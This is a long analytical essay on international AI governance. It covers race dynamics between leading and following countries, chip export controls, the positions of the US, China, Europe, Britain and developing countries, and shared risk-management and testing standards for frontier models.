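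Firms that prefer the same outcome do not always reach it. Fudenberg and Koh found that, of the two outcomes, only racing is stable when the risk is low and only keeping pace is stable when it is high. In between, either can be stable, depending on what each firm expects of the other. When firms keep pace, the leader pauses at some point while the follower continues at full speed until it catches up, so the leader's caution ends its lead instead of preserving it.

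Copying also makes a lead hard to keep. Anthropic says Chinese laboratories stay close partly through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. If so, faster American research speeds up Chinese research too, and the lead stays small however fast the leader moves. But the leader would also lose less of its lead by slowing down, because followers that copy would slow down as well. The essay *America First* makes this point about open models built outside the United States. It relies on one researcher's rough estimate of how much those models owe to frontier models, and its author is unsure how reliable the estimate is.

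Armstrong and colleagues mention that teams could agree to be safer, but their formulas leave agreements out. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can pause work on superintelligence or race, with an assumed 15% risk of catastrophe. Both race when they are nearly level and fear defeat more than catastrophe, and both pause when they fear catastrophe enough. In some cases, each would pause if it trusted the other to do the same.

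With a wider gap, the leader may be careful and pause while the follower races recklessly, because the follower sees a small chance of overtaking. This result depends heavily on how bad governments think a loss of control would be. Two of the researchers behind it belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

Trust and information matter more when rivals can respond to each other. Using another model, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds that two firms stop at a definite point if the risk grows large enough, they see each other's decisions immediately, and they know each other to be rational. If each learns too slowly that the other has stopped, both may race until disaster. So knowing what a rival is doing now can make restraint possible, even though knowing its capability before a one-off race makes restraint less likely.

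### The security dilemma

*Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* (Xiao, 2025) applies the idea of a *security dilemma* to China and the United States. The American political scientist John Herz introduced the term in 1950 for a situation in which states make each other less safe by trying to protect themselves. No authority stands above them, so each fears what the other might intend and takes defensive measures that look threatening to the other.

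Xiao, who writes for Tsinghua University in Beijing, finds all of these elements in the AI rivalry between the United States and China. No universal, binding treaty restrains the two countries. The United States speaks of "winning the AI race" and restricts technology exports in the name of national security. China sees these restrictions as an attempt to contain it and deny it legitimate progress. Mistrust leaves less room to cooperate on AI risks. To reduce mistrust, Xiao recommends open official channels, agreement on which subjects are too sensitive for cooperation, and joint safety work on the rest.

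The security dilemma explains the fear well, but it can also arise between equally strong countries. A gap makes it worse because the follower has more to lose if its suspicions are correct. Xiao's evidence that the rivalry has made both sides less secure is also weak, because it consists largely of surveys showing a widespread sense of insecurity, which the wars in Ukraine and the Middle East could also explain.

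*China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications* (Qi, 2026) argues that the military rivalry between the two countries is worse than a security dilemma because both want to change the balance in their own favour. If Qi is right, reassurance alone won't end the competition, since each side's suspicions about the other are partly correct.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) expresses the fear of falling behind as a formula, in which a country's security equals its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. Under this formula, a country that pauses alone always becomes less secure. But that conclusion depends on leaving out the risk of catastrophe. If an unsafe system could destroy both countries, a country might gain security by slowing down even while its rival continued.

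A very large lead might also provoke a rival to do more than speed up its research. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks how China would react to an overwhelming American advantage. Some researchers have suggested that a threat to sabotage a rival's data centres could keep both countries cooperating. If such threats were credible, holding a lead would be most dangerous when it seemed about to become decisive.

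### Dependence on foreign systems

Countries that rely on another country's AI also worry that they could lose access to it. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the US Senate for Anthropic, said that in September 2025 the company barred businesses majority-owned by entities based in China or other restricted countries from using its models, wherever those businesses were located. A firm in Singapore with a Chinese parent could therefore lose its AI supplier without breaking any law in Singapore.

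Suppliers have their own reasons to encourage dependence. Anthropic lists worldwide distribution of a country's AI as one of four fronts in the competition between the United States and China. A government that hears its country described as a place where the two compete will probably want an alternative supplier.

Dependence on foreign suppliers gives China a reason to hurry, because it can build its own systems and fears losing access to others'. Most countries lack that ability and have little power to insist on safety when a supplier can cut them off. Their national systems add little to the race as long as they stay far behind, because in Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader that knows everyone's capability responds only to its closest rival. Using several suppliers would reduce the danger of a cut-off, but it would not protect a country from a flaw that the suppliers had all copied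 from one another.

### Chip export controls

US restrictions on sales of advanced AI chips and the tools for making them are the most important real-world attempt to hold a lead. Chhabra told the Senate that access to these chips and tools was the most significant factor within American control that could let China close the gap.

US policy on AI chip exports to China has changed often. In April 2025, the Trump administration halted these exports, including those of the H20, which Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits. It reversed the decision three months later (Becher, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). The government later approved sales of the more powerful H200, but in July 2026 a US official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*).

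By August, China was itself limiting chip imports. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that ByteDance and Tencent received the first H200s after Chinese officials approved the imports case by case. Each company had US permission to buy chips, thought to be up to 100,000, but most of them had to stay outside mainland China.

Chinese companies could also rent restricted chips in other countries. In mid-November 2026, the United States issued a rule that treats remote access to powerful AI chips as an export, so renting large blocks of them now requires a licence. Providers have until 17 February 2027 to get one or cut off access, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), which summarises a chip research firm's work. The firm's data suggest that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips reached China despite the controls.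 One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

The controls have probably slowed China's growth in computing power. Anthropic cites an analysis projecting that the chips made by Huawei, the leading Chinese chip designer, will provide 4% as much total processing performance as Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Anthropic also reports that executives at top Chinese laboratories call the chip shortage a main constraint. The executives have little reason to exaggerate the shortage to help Washington, but they might do so to win more support from Beijing.

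It is harder to tell how much the controls slowed China's models. The United States has several times as much computing power as China, yet Chinese models have usually trailed by only months. Anthropic argues that Chinese laboratories have kept up because they have talented staff, exploit loopholes and copy American models. Computing power may also matter less than supporters of the controls believe. Both explanations fit the evidence, and nobody can observe what China would have built with unrestricted imports.

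Critics say the controls made China self-reliant sooner, and James reports that domestic chips are taking over the Chinese market. Anthropic replies that China began its large chip programmes years before the controls and still cannot match American supply. Both claims can be true, because Chinese chipmakers can win most of a market with few imports while the country's total computing power falls further behind America's. The controls have probably given Chinese chipmakers more customers, but so have Beijing's own import limits. There is little sign yet that Chinese chips will soon equal the best American ones.

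In the race model's terms, the controls seem to have increased the American lead, and Xiao's account suggests they also increased enmity. We can't measure either well enough to say whether the ratio between them rose or fell.

### Willingness to accept a common standard

A leading country can most easily bear the burden of a safety standard when it is far ahead, but it then needs its rival's consent less. Anthropic thinks talks with China would go best if the United States kept a large advantage. Amodei has said that democracies should slow down only as far as they can while keeping their lead over China, according to Chen (2026), in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*.

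A follower has reason to reject a standard that would preserve the gap. Chen quotes Xin Qiang of Fudan University, who says that AI governance should not lock in existing technological advantages. An agreement that froze every country's models at their present level would lock in those advantages. A rule requiring extra safeguards above some level of dangerous ability would bind the leader first, and the follower could catch up in the meantime. Such a rule would appeal more to the follower than a freeze would, and less to the leader.

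A common standard would burden near-equal rivals more evenly, but they are also the most tempted to break it. Their willingness to comply would depend on how likely they think a disaster is and whether they can check on each other. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to write joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare ways of verifying compliance.

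The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Within a week, President Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety and instead announced a voluntary accord among six American technology companies (The Star, 2026, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*). The leading country and the one behind it are evidently willing to talk, but the American government has not yet shown that it would accept limits shared with China.

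## What countries ask for, depending on their side of the gap

If a country's place in AI research decided its position in negotiations, the leading country would oppose international limits, because they would mostly restrict its own companies. The country in second place would want limits that slowed the leader more than itself. Countries with little research would ask for chips, training and money. Some of them might also want strict limits on frontier models, since they don't build any and would lose little.

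Governments' requests broadly follow this pattern, but several countries depart from it. Some have changed their position even though their standing in AI research stayed much the same.

### The United States

The Trump administration wants each country to govern AI for itself and to add few new rules. In September 2025, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to take central control of AI.

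The G20's *Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* set out the American case most fully. Ministers from the G20, a group of large economies, adopted the principles in September 2026 at a meeting the United States hosted in North Carolina. Under them, governments should first apply the rules they already have for each sector, and add new rules only to fill gaps. A medicines regulator already knows how to judge evidence about patients and has the power to act on it, while a new AI agency would have to learn. Governments should also consider the harm caused by delay, since some patients will go undiagnosed if a tool that detects tumours reaches hospitals a year late. The ministers called on countries to "preserve national sovereignty" in governing technology, and they want international cooperation to be voluntary.

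A supporter could add that national mistakes are easier to correct, because a country's legislature can repeal a bad rule, while changing a bad global rule takes the agreement of many governments. The argument is weaker for frontier models. A model that can help someone break into computer networks is dangerous before any hospital or bank buys it, so no sector's regulator is clearly responsible.

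According to Tanner and colleagues, the US administration sent an official from the White House science office to Geneva, and the official spoke about AI adoption, economic growth and liberty. Less than two weeks earlier, the United States and 34 other countries had signed a statement supporting a "pro-growth approach" to AI.

All this fits the prediction about leaders, but US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that all 20 countries had agreed to the ministers' statement, which includes the principles (IANS, 2026). In the same week, China objected to parts of a separate text from G20 finance ministers, according to MLex's *G20 members agree to innovation statement, split with China on global trade* (2026). China was evidently willing to object to texts it disliked, so it either shares some of the American enthusiasm for deployment or thought the principles were too vague to affect it.

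### China

Chinese leaders want the UN at the centre of AI governance and developers to share their work openly. They also accuse powerful countries of using national security to hold others back. Xi (2026) made this case in *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, delivered at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July. He asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and placing one country's security above that of others. Xi did not name the United States, but Michigan Public's *China's Xi calls for step up of global effort in AI* (2026) connects the complaint with American-led restrictions on technology exports.

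The strongest version of the Chinese case is that AI's risks reach every country and only the UN gives every country a seat. Without the UN, the argument goes, whoever controls the best chips decides which countries may develop. In *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, a report for the World Internet Conference, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2025) argue that one country's regulations can't contain risks that cross borders, and that export controls leave less room for cooperation on safety. Xi also warned that unequal development could become a "new historical injustice".

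The Chinese position covers safety as well as development. Xi called for monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and for steadily better measures against loss of control. The conference's hosts went further in the 15-point *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (Jiemian, 2026), asking the world's leading AI companies to pursue research "with prudence", fit their models with guardrails and deploy frontier models safely. This request applies to Alibaba and DeepSeek as well as OpenAI, and the Carolina Principles contain nothing as demanding for frontier developers. The hosts also want countries to recognise one another's standards and all countries to have equal "rights, opportunities and rules".

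The statement is not binding, and participants did not have to sign it. Xinhua published the Chinese version, *2026世界人工智能大会暨人工智能全球治理高级别会议主席声明* (2026), on the first day of the four-day conference, so the hosts had finished it before most of the discussions took place.

China's support for open source is also qualified. The hosts want countries to encourage it "in a responsible manner" and to respect companies' own choices, so a Chinese company could stop publishing its weights without contradicting the statement. At an expert meeting that Tanner and colleagues summarised, participants had already noticed Chinese developers mixing open and staged releases under commercial pressure.

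China can more easily support the UN while the UN has no power to inspect laboratories. It also founded the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) outside the UN, although the hosts say WAICO will follow the UN Charter and admit any country. This approach suits a country in second place, which gains from weaker export controls and from support in the General Assembly, and has not yet had to accept a limit in return.

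### The European Union and Britain

The EU already has binding rules in its AI Act, and would like other countries not to undercut them. Speaking for the EU in Geneva, Roberto Viola, a senior European Commission official, argued that governments need trustworthy scientific evidence from an independent source, and cautioned them against a "race to the bottom". A common minimum would prevent such a race, in which countries relax their rules one after another to compete for AI companies, and all end up with less protection than they would have chosen together.

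Europe gives up little by taking this position, because it has so few notable models. Its large market also gives its laws influence over foreign companies, which partly makes up for its weakness in research. But European governments act as though strict rules have drawbacks. The EU has postponed the Act's obligations for high-risk systems, and in June 2026 it joined Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain initiative, along with Germany, Greece and the Netherlands.

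Britain is the most active of the middle-ranking countries. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI, which the government hopes to agree while Britain chairs the G20 in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four "guardrails":

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
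- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- AI serves good purposes, such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham explained the reasons to a committee of MPs the same day (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). He quoted a letter in which Britain's AI Security Institute warned that AI's abilities could grow faster than people's ability to control them, though the institute called this highly uncertain. More AI-assisted cyberattacks had been reported in November than in the previous six months combined, though the rise in reports may partly reflect victims looking harder for signs of AI. Some people in the leading laboratories had also told the government that it needed to intervene, which is striking because these companies have the most to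 lose from rules.

It isn't clear how binding the Compact would be. Burnham has not proposed a treaty, and Britain wants an international agreement before it passes its own AI law, despite pressure from Parliament, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). The plan depends on Britain being accepted as an honest broker, a role Burnham claimed for it in September, according to Stanciuc's *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (2026). Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek account of Politico's reporting, lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a tight timetable among the obstacles.

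The fourth guardrail may be the hardest to agree on. Burnham told the MPs that developers should concentrate their models in the hands of good actors. But China's leaders want models to be open, and countries that don't build models will ask who decides which actors are good.

Britain also builds few notable models, but it has a leading testing institute. Two of its four guardrails, on disclosure and independent checks, require that expertise. Other governments also seem to prefer arrangements that suit their strengths. The United States has the strongest companies and wants them to be free to sell. China has strong open-weight models and praises openness, while the EU has a large market and favours law. A country's strengths may therefore predict what it asks for better than its research rank does.

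### India, Africa and the demand for capacity

India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. In *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends*, a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, Yao (2026) observes that this summit and the one in Paris moved attention from safety to development, innovation and investment. Both the United States and China endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which was voluntary.

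India's domestic programme helps explain why it emphasises access. The government wants "sovereign AI", or systems that the country itself controls, and is building datasets in more than 22 Indian languages. For people whose language a chatbot handles badly, the most immediate problem with AI is that it does not work for them. India has enough researchers but is short of chips and money, which is the main reason it asks for access.

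Brazil plans to invest about $4 billion in AI over four years, and President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva has repeatedly criticised large technology companies for monopolising AI. Malaysia has what Yao calls a sovereign AI ecosystem, which a local company runs on Chinese chips and DeepSeek's models. It is sovereign in the sense that Malaysians run the system and hold the data, but they would still need a foreign supplier to replace the chips.

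Poorer countries can't finance such programmes themselves. The South Centre (2026), an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, told the Geneva Dialogue that governments should carry out the commitments they have already made, "backed by financing & measurable progress". The demand for measurement is sensible, because anyone can check whether a donor has kept a promise to train 500 safety engineers by 2028, but not whether it has broken a promise to "support capacity".

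At a summit in Kigali in April 2025, African governments backed a declaration that proposed a $60 billion Africa AI Fund, to be raised from governments, companies and philanthropists. South Africa used its G20 presidency that year to start a smaller initiative, which plans five AI innovation centres across the continent for uses such as farming, health care and education.

The argument for building capacity before accepting constraints is partly about safety. If a treaty required every state to test frontier models before allowing their use, a state without trained evaluators could ban the models, ignore the treaty or accept a certificate from the country that built them. A few dozen evaluators would give it some control over the risk, which none of these options would.

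But "capacity first" can become a reason never to accept constraints, because a government may never think it has enough capacity. Much of what governments call capacity building also pays for using AI, such as courses on weather apps for farmers, which don't train inspectors. Donors and recipients would need to budget separately for AI use and oversight to show that the money made anyone safer.

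### What the Geneva Dialogue agreed

The co-chairs' summary of the July 2026 Dialogue lists four areas of "emerging convergence", according to an abstract published by the UN Innovation Network. The first is that AI holds great promise if countries weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity, "not access alone". The second is that divides in computing power, data and skills persist, and that narrowing them takes sustained investment and access to technology. The third concerns human rights, particularly the protection of children. The fourth is that no government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and that the UN offers a place to bring them together.

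Few governments would object to any of these points. The second comes closest to a dispute, because access to technology is hard to reconcile with controls on chip exports, but it does not mention those controls. The fourth calls for "interoperable" approaches, meaning national systems that can work together, so each country would keep its own rules. It includes the UN as a place to meet, without authority over anyone.

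The abstract has no matching list of disagreements, but they are clearer in the consultations before the Dialogue, which drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity building first. Most other groups, which included companies, researchers and civil society, ranked safety first.

This fits the prediction, because most governments are in countries that do little frontier research. But if a country's place in research were the whole explanation, activists and academics in poorer countries should have ranked capacity first too. Governments everywhere are responsible for jobs and growth, which may affect their priorities as much as their country's research does. Settling this would require sorting the submissions by country as well as by type of author.

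*The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, observes that governments and companies also disagree about what the risks are, which safeguards those risks require and who should set them.

### Help with capacity in return for safety rules

People often propose a bargain between the two sides. Countries with advanced AI would provide money, training, computing power and access to models. In return, the others would accept common safety rules. These might require them to report incidents, act against criminals who misuse AI and stop companies on their territory from running models that fail agreed tests.

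A similar bargain worked under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, in which countries agreed to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Developing countries received extra time, and since 1991 richer countries have paid more than $4 billion into a fund that covers the added costs of switching. Parties also restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out, which made staying out less attractive.

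Rich countries had a strong reason to pay under the ozone agreement, because developing countries' growing use of ozone-depleting chemicals would have undone it. AI is different because most countries that ask for AI capacity are nowhere near building a frontier model, and the most dangerous work takes place in the countries that would pay. To be worth much, an AI agreement would have to bind the paying countries as well as the recipients, since otherwise it would not address the largest risks.

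The recipients do have something to offer, as the table shows.

| Party | What it could offer | What it could withhold |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Advanced chips, cloud computing, the best closed models | Any of these, often within days |
| China | Open-weight models, training, cheaper equipment | Future models and equipment, but not published weights |
| EU and Britain | Testing expertise, access to large markets | The same, though lost sales also hurt their own customers |
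| Countries with little research | Signatures, policing of misuse, incident reports, sites for data centres | The same, but with much effect only as a group |

The two sides' threats are unequal because one official in Washington can hold up a model, while a hundred governments would have to act together to deny an agreement its legitimacy. Delays affect even close US allies. A UK parliamentary committee chair said the United States "has delayed our access to particular advanced models in recent weeks". Tanner and colleagues found that many countries in Pax Silica wanted reassurance about access to American frontier models after the US government held up Anthropic's Fable 5.

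This is a good reason for recipients to prefer capacity to access. A supplier can cancel an account, but it can't take back what an engineer has learned. (The engineer may still emigrate, as India knows.)

Open-weight models also complicate the bargain. Participants in the same expert meeting suggested that China had done more for other countries' capacity through its open models than through diplomatic promises. But a developer cannot offer published weights in exchange for safety commitments, because everybody already has them.

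Nobody has funded a bargain on the scale its supporters want. In New Delhi, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a $3 billion Global Fund on AI to build basic capacity in developing countries. That is about 1% of what private investors put into American AI companies in 2025. An earlier UN report, which Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh mention, discussed voluntary ways to finance such help, under which no government would have to contribute.

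China's clearest pledge is Xi's offer of 5,000 places on training programmes and seminars for developing countries over five years. Divided among the 134 members of the G77, the main group of developing countries at the UN, that is seven or eight places per country per year. Xi also promised AI cooperation centres with six regional and political groups, including the African Union, and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries. He gave no budget for any of this in the speech.

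The American Pax Fund expects to make three agreements of between $1 million and $50 million each for a system that speeds up shipments of chips and minerals, starting with Panama's ports. Even the maximum total of $150 million would be less than a twentieth of what Brazil plans to spend at home, and the system does little to help anyone develop or test AI. Britain has offered other countries the expertise of its AI Security Institute, which would address the governance gap directly, but it hasn't said how many countries could use it.

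None of these offers publicly requires the recipient to accept safety rules. Competition between the donors probably makes such conditions harder to impose. If the United States offered a government chips on the condition that it police misuse, and China offered equipment without that condition, the government could take China's offer. The bargain would therefore work best if the two main suppliers agreed on the conditions, but they are far from agreement.

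### Where the prediction fails

American policy is the clearest evidence against the prediction, because it changed while the country's research lead did not. The 2024 election explains the change much better than the research gap does. In March 2024, the United States sponsored the UN General Assembly's first resolution on AI, about making it safe and trustworthy, and that November it helped found the international testing network. In January 2025, President Trump revoked President Biden's main order on AI safety, and a few weeks later the United States refused to sign the Paris declaration.

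Britain's position has also changed, though its standing in AI research has stayed much the same. It hosted the first AI safety summit in 2023, refused to sign the Paris summit's declaration in 2025 and now campaigns for global guardrails.

The United States is also divided internally. California's law SB 53 requires frontier developers to report certain incidents, and California and New York have coordinated their definitions of an AI incident. This does not fit the prediction that places with more frontier research are less willing to regulate, because California has more of it than anywhere else in the world. The federal government, by contrast, ruled out mandatory licensing in its June 2026 order.

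In the discussion that Tanner and colleagues recorded, speakers said that Chinese developers talk about superintelligence much as American ones do, while Chinese government policy focuses on spreading AI through the economy. Participants disagreed about whether Chinese policymakers already take the risk of catastrophe seriously or will do so only once they see evidence of far more capable AI.

Under the prediction, countries with little research could also demand strict limits, but few governments have done so for frontier models. They have pushed harder for limits on weapons. In February 2023, Latin American and Caribbean states meeting in Costa Rica called for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons that would include prohibitions. Costa Rica has since joined Pax Silica, so a government can want strict limits on one use of AI and closer ties with the leading country on another.

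For civilian AI, calls for prohibitions come more from civil society. The Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) reports that participants at an event after the Dialogue, many of them from Africa, Asia and Latin America, asked for "redlines" that AI must not cross and a principle that people must be able to control it. They also complained that their participation was too often symbolic. Governments in these regions may share these fears but stay silent to avoid offending the countries that supply their technology.

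### Whether "inclusiveness" serves a great power

Critics suspect that China talks about inclusive AI to gain influence. According to DW (2026), Beijing bases its argument for its own vision of global governance on "open source" and "inclusive AI", which are also part of a challenge to American dominance. Some of the experts in Tanner and colleagues' account said WAICO offered more optics than clear commitments. WAICO is based in Shanghai, and countries that train their officials in China and run Chinese models may hesitate to criticise Chinese AI.

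The suspicion is reasonable, but it also applies to small clubs. The State Department coordinates Pax Silica, whose members hope that joining will secure them American technology. Pax Silica has no public plan, and several of the same experts wondered what it offered members. Countries outside the G7 attend its summits only by invitation. A small club is quicker, and its members may trust one another enough to share secrets they would never give to 193 governments, but it leaves out most of the people its decisions affect.

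A government deciding whether to join either kind of group can ask what it would still have after a dispute with the sponsor, without having to judge the sponsor's motives. Yao, writing from Shanghai, says cooperation should build lasting local abilities without "new forms of technological dependency". By that standard, a trained evaluator or a dataset in the country's own language is worth having from either power, while a data centre that only one foreign company can repair is worth much less.

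## Shared risk standards: what could be made common, and by whom

The Chinese hosts in Shanghai want countries to recognise one another's AI standards. EU officials want a common minimum standard, and Britain wants independent experts to be able to check developers' work. All three are asking for common standards, which can mean shared names for the risks, a shared process for managing them, shared tests, shared limits on dangerous abilities, or an agreement to accept one another's test results.

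Shared risk standards are generally harder to adopt the more control a government has to give up. Indonesia could adopt an international definition of "AI agent" without changing any decision it makes. If it accepted a foreign certificate that a model is safe, a foreign body would be deciding for it whether the model is safe.

### Names for the risks

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, publish standards that national standards bodies negotiate and vote on. One of these, ISO/IEC 22989, already provides a basic vocabulary of common AI terms. It does not rank dangers, so lists of frontier risks come from other sources.

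Those lists have become quite similar. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show they comply with the AI Act. It names four systemic risks: cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Developers must also follow a structured process to look for other risks, as Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) explains. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has the same four headings.

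A Chinese list is nearly identical. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute, and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, wrote the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework 2.0. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a companion document for open-weight models, lists that framework's categories as cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks, large-scale persuasion and manipulation, and loss of control. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* covers similar risks but has no category for manipulation.

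The Chinese government's own list is much broader and more political. The national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, released its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) on 14 September 2026, according to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The risks it lists range from false outputs and biased data to robots that injure people and agents that escape control. They also include "certain countries" using export controls to cut off the supply of chips and software, an entry the United States could hardly accept in a common list.

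### Routines for managing risk

A management standard describes how an organisation should find and manage risks. The leading one for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023. A company that follows it writes an AI policy, assigns responsibility, assesses risks, chooses controls, audits itself and fixes the problems it finds. An outside auditor can then certify the company. ISO/IEC 23894, published earlier in 2023, gives more detailed guidance on risk management but is not designed for certification.

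The American equivalent is the AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023. It is voluntary and has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Suppose a company in Nairobi builds a chatbot that advises people on loans. Under "govern", the company decides who is responsible for the chatbot. Under "map", it works out who will use the chatbot and how it could hurt them, for example by quoting the wrong interest rate. It measures the problem by asking the chatbot a thousand test questions and counting the errors, and manages it by fixing, restricting or withdrawing the product.

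Management standards spread easily because a company can follow their steps in any country and with any model. But a company in Nairobi, for example, still has to decide how many wrong interest rates from its model are too many. NIST's framework explicitly leaves the tolerable level of risk to its users, and ISO/IEC 42001 has each organisation set its own criteria.

TC260's framework is also partly a management standard. Officials grade a risk by where and how widely people use the system and how intelligent it is, then match the safeguards to the grade. The committee introduced grading in 2025, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. Li Yangchun, of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, said evaluation under version 3.0 combines companies' self-assessments, third-party checks and spot checks by regulators.

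In 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), an official from the Cyberspace Administration of China, which supervised the framework's drafting, said the country lacked routine professional tests for poisoned training data, back doors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails. The framework is not mandatory, but Wen Yuheng, a law professor interviewed in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), expects regulators to use it as a benchmark.

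### Tests

Two honest evaluators can get very different results from the same model. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of breaking into a practice computer system on each attempt. An evaluator who allows one attempt per system will report a success rate of about 10%. One who allows ten attempts and counts any success will report about 65%, since the chance of failing ten independent attempts is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Better tools or a larger computing budget can also change the result, so a shared test has to fix the number of attempts, the tools and the computing budget as well as the questions.

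The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government testing institutes, has run joint testing exercises. The first, in 2024, was a small pilot on one of Meta's Llama models. In the second, the institutes tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including Kiswahili, Telugu and Farsi, using more than 6,000 newly translated prompts. They found that safety behaviour varied between languages and that automated scoring needed human checks. A model that has passed a safety test in English may therefore need another test before people use it in Telugu.

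The third exercise, in 2025, covered AI agents. Singapore's institute led tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain's led tests on cyberattacks. All ten members except the United States took part. They were mainly studying how to run such tests, so they did not rank the models.

This work fed into the Network's February 2026 consensus on automated evaluations, in which software gives a model tasks and scores its answers. Members agreed on good practice for designing and reporting these tests, but listed questions they could not yet settle. Qiao and colleagues want countries to go further and coordinate safety evaluations so that others can compare the results and review the evidence.

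The Network's members can test Chinese open-weight models without China's consent. Chinese evaluators can likewise test any American model on sale to them. Concordia AI's monitoring platform runs the same tests on models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, which introduced the platform in 2025, explains that developers' assessments of their own models are not standardised or independently verified. A shared test can so spread without a treaty, as long as evaluators can use the models.

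### Limits on dangerous abilities

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer must add safeguards or stop. The leading international instrument is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies made in Seoul in May 2024. Each company promised to define the point at which severe risks become intolerable, to publish its approach, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that point.

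The commitments let each company choose its own thresholds, and the choices differ. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that companies' frameworks vary in their risk tiers, in how often they require tests, and in how much margin they leave between a test result and the threshold. Some companies plan to delete a dangerous model's weights, while others would only pause development.

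Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) write in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that new laws increasingly rely on these frameworks to hold companies to account. That works only if a framework defines how much risk the company will tolerate, because otherwise an outsider can't tell whether the company has broken its promise.

Companies can also change what they have promised. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if they approach a red line, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). Some of them now make a pause depend on what competitors do. The institute campaigns against superintelligence, so its grades may be harsh, but anyone can check for changes in the pledges by comparing successive versions of the companies' documents.

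The retreat is a good argument for a common threshold. A company that stops alone loses ground to its rivals. It would lose much less if they had to stop at the same point, though it would still have to believe that they would.

### Help with cyberattacks under two frameworks

The EU Code and the Chinese Framework 2.0 both contain rules for models that could help attackers break into computers. This risk is hard to regulate because defenders want models with the same abilities. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, points out that a model that finds software flaws can speed up repairs as well as attacks.

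Suppose a developer has trained a model that is unusually good at finding such flaws. Under the EU Code, the developer must treat cyber offence as a systemic risk and define measurable tiers of capability. It then tests the model, usually with help from outside evaluators, and decides whether the risk is acceptable after allowing for safeguards and a safety margin. If the risk is not acceptable, it must add safeguards or hold the model back. It must also send the EU's AI Office a report on its reasoning.

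Each developer defines its own risk tiers. METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, has drafted a sample framework based mainly on the Code. The sample defines an unacceptable tier as a level of risk that would be unacceptable "without adequate safety and security measures". A model that can do great damage may therefore still go on sale if the developer can block or detect misuse.

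Under Framework 2.0, the developer compares the model with lines set by Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI. A *yellow line* is an early warning, and a *red line* marks an unacceptable outcome. To estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be, the developer considers where people will use the model, who might misuse it and what it enables them to do. A model below the yellow line is in the green zone, and the developer can release it with standard measures. A model in the yellow zone needs stronger safeguards and authorisation. If the model is in the red zone, the developer should restrict its development and deployment.

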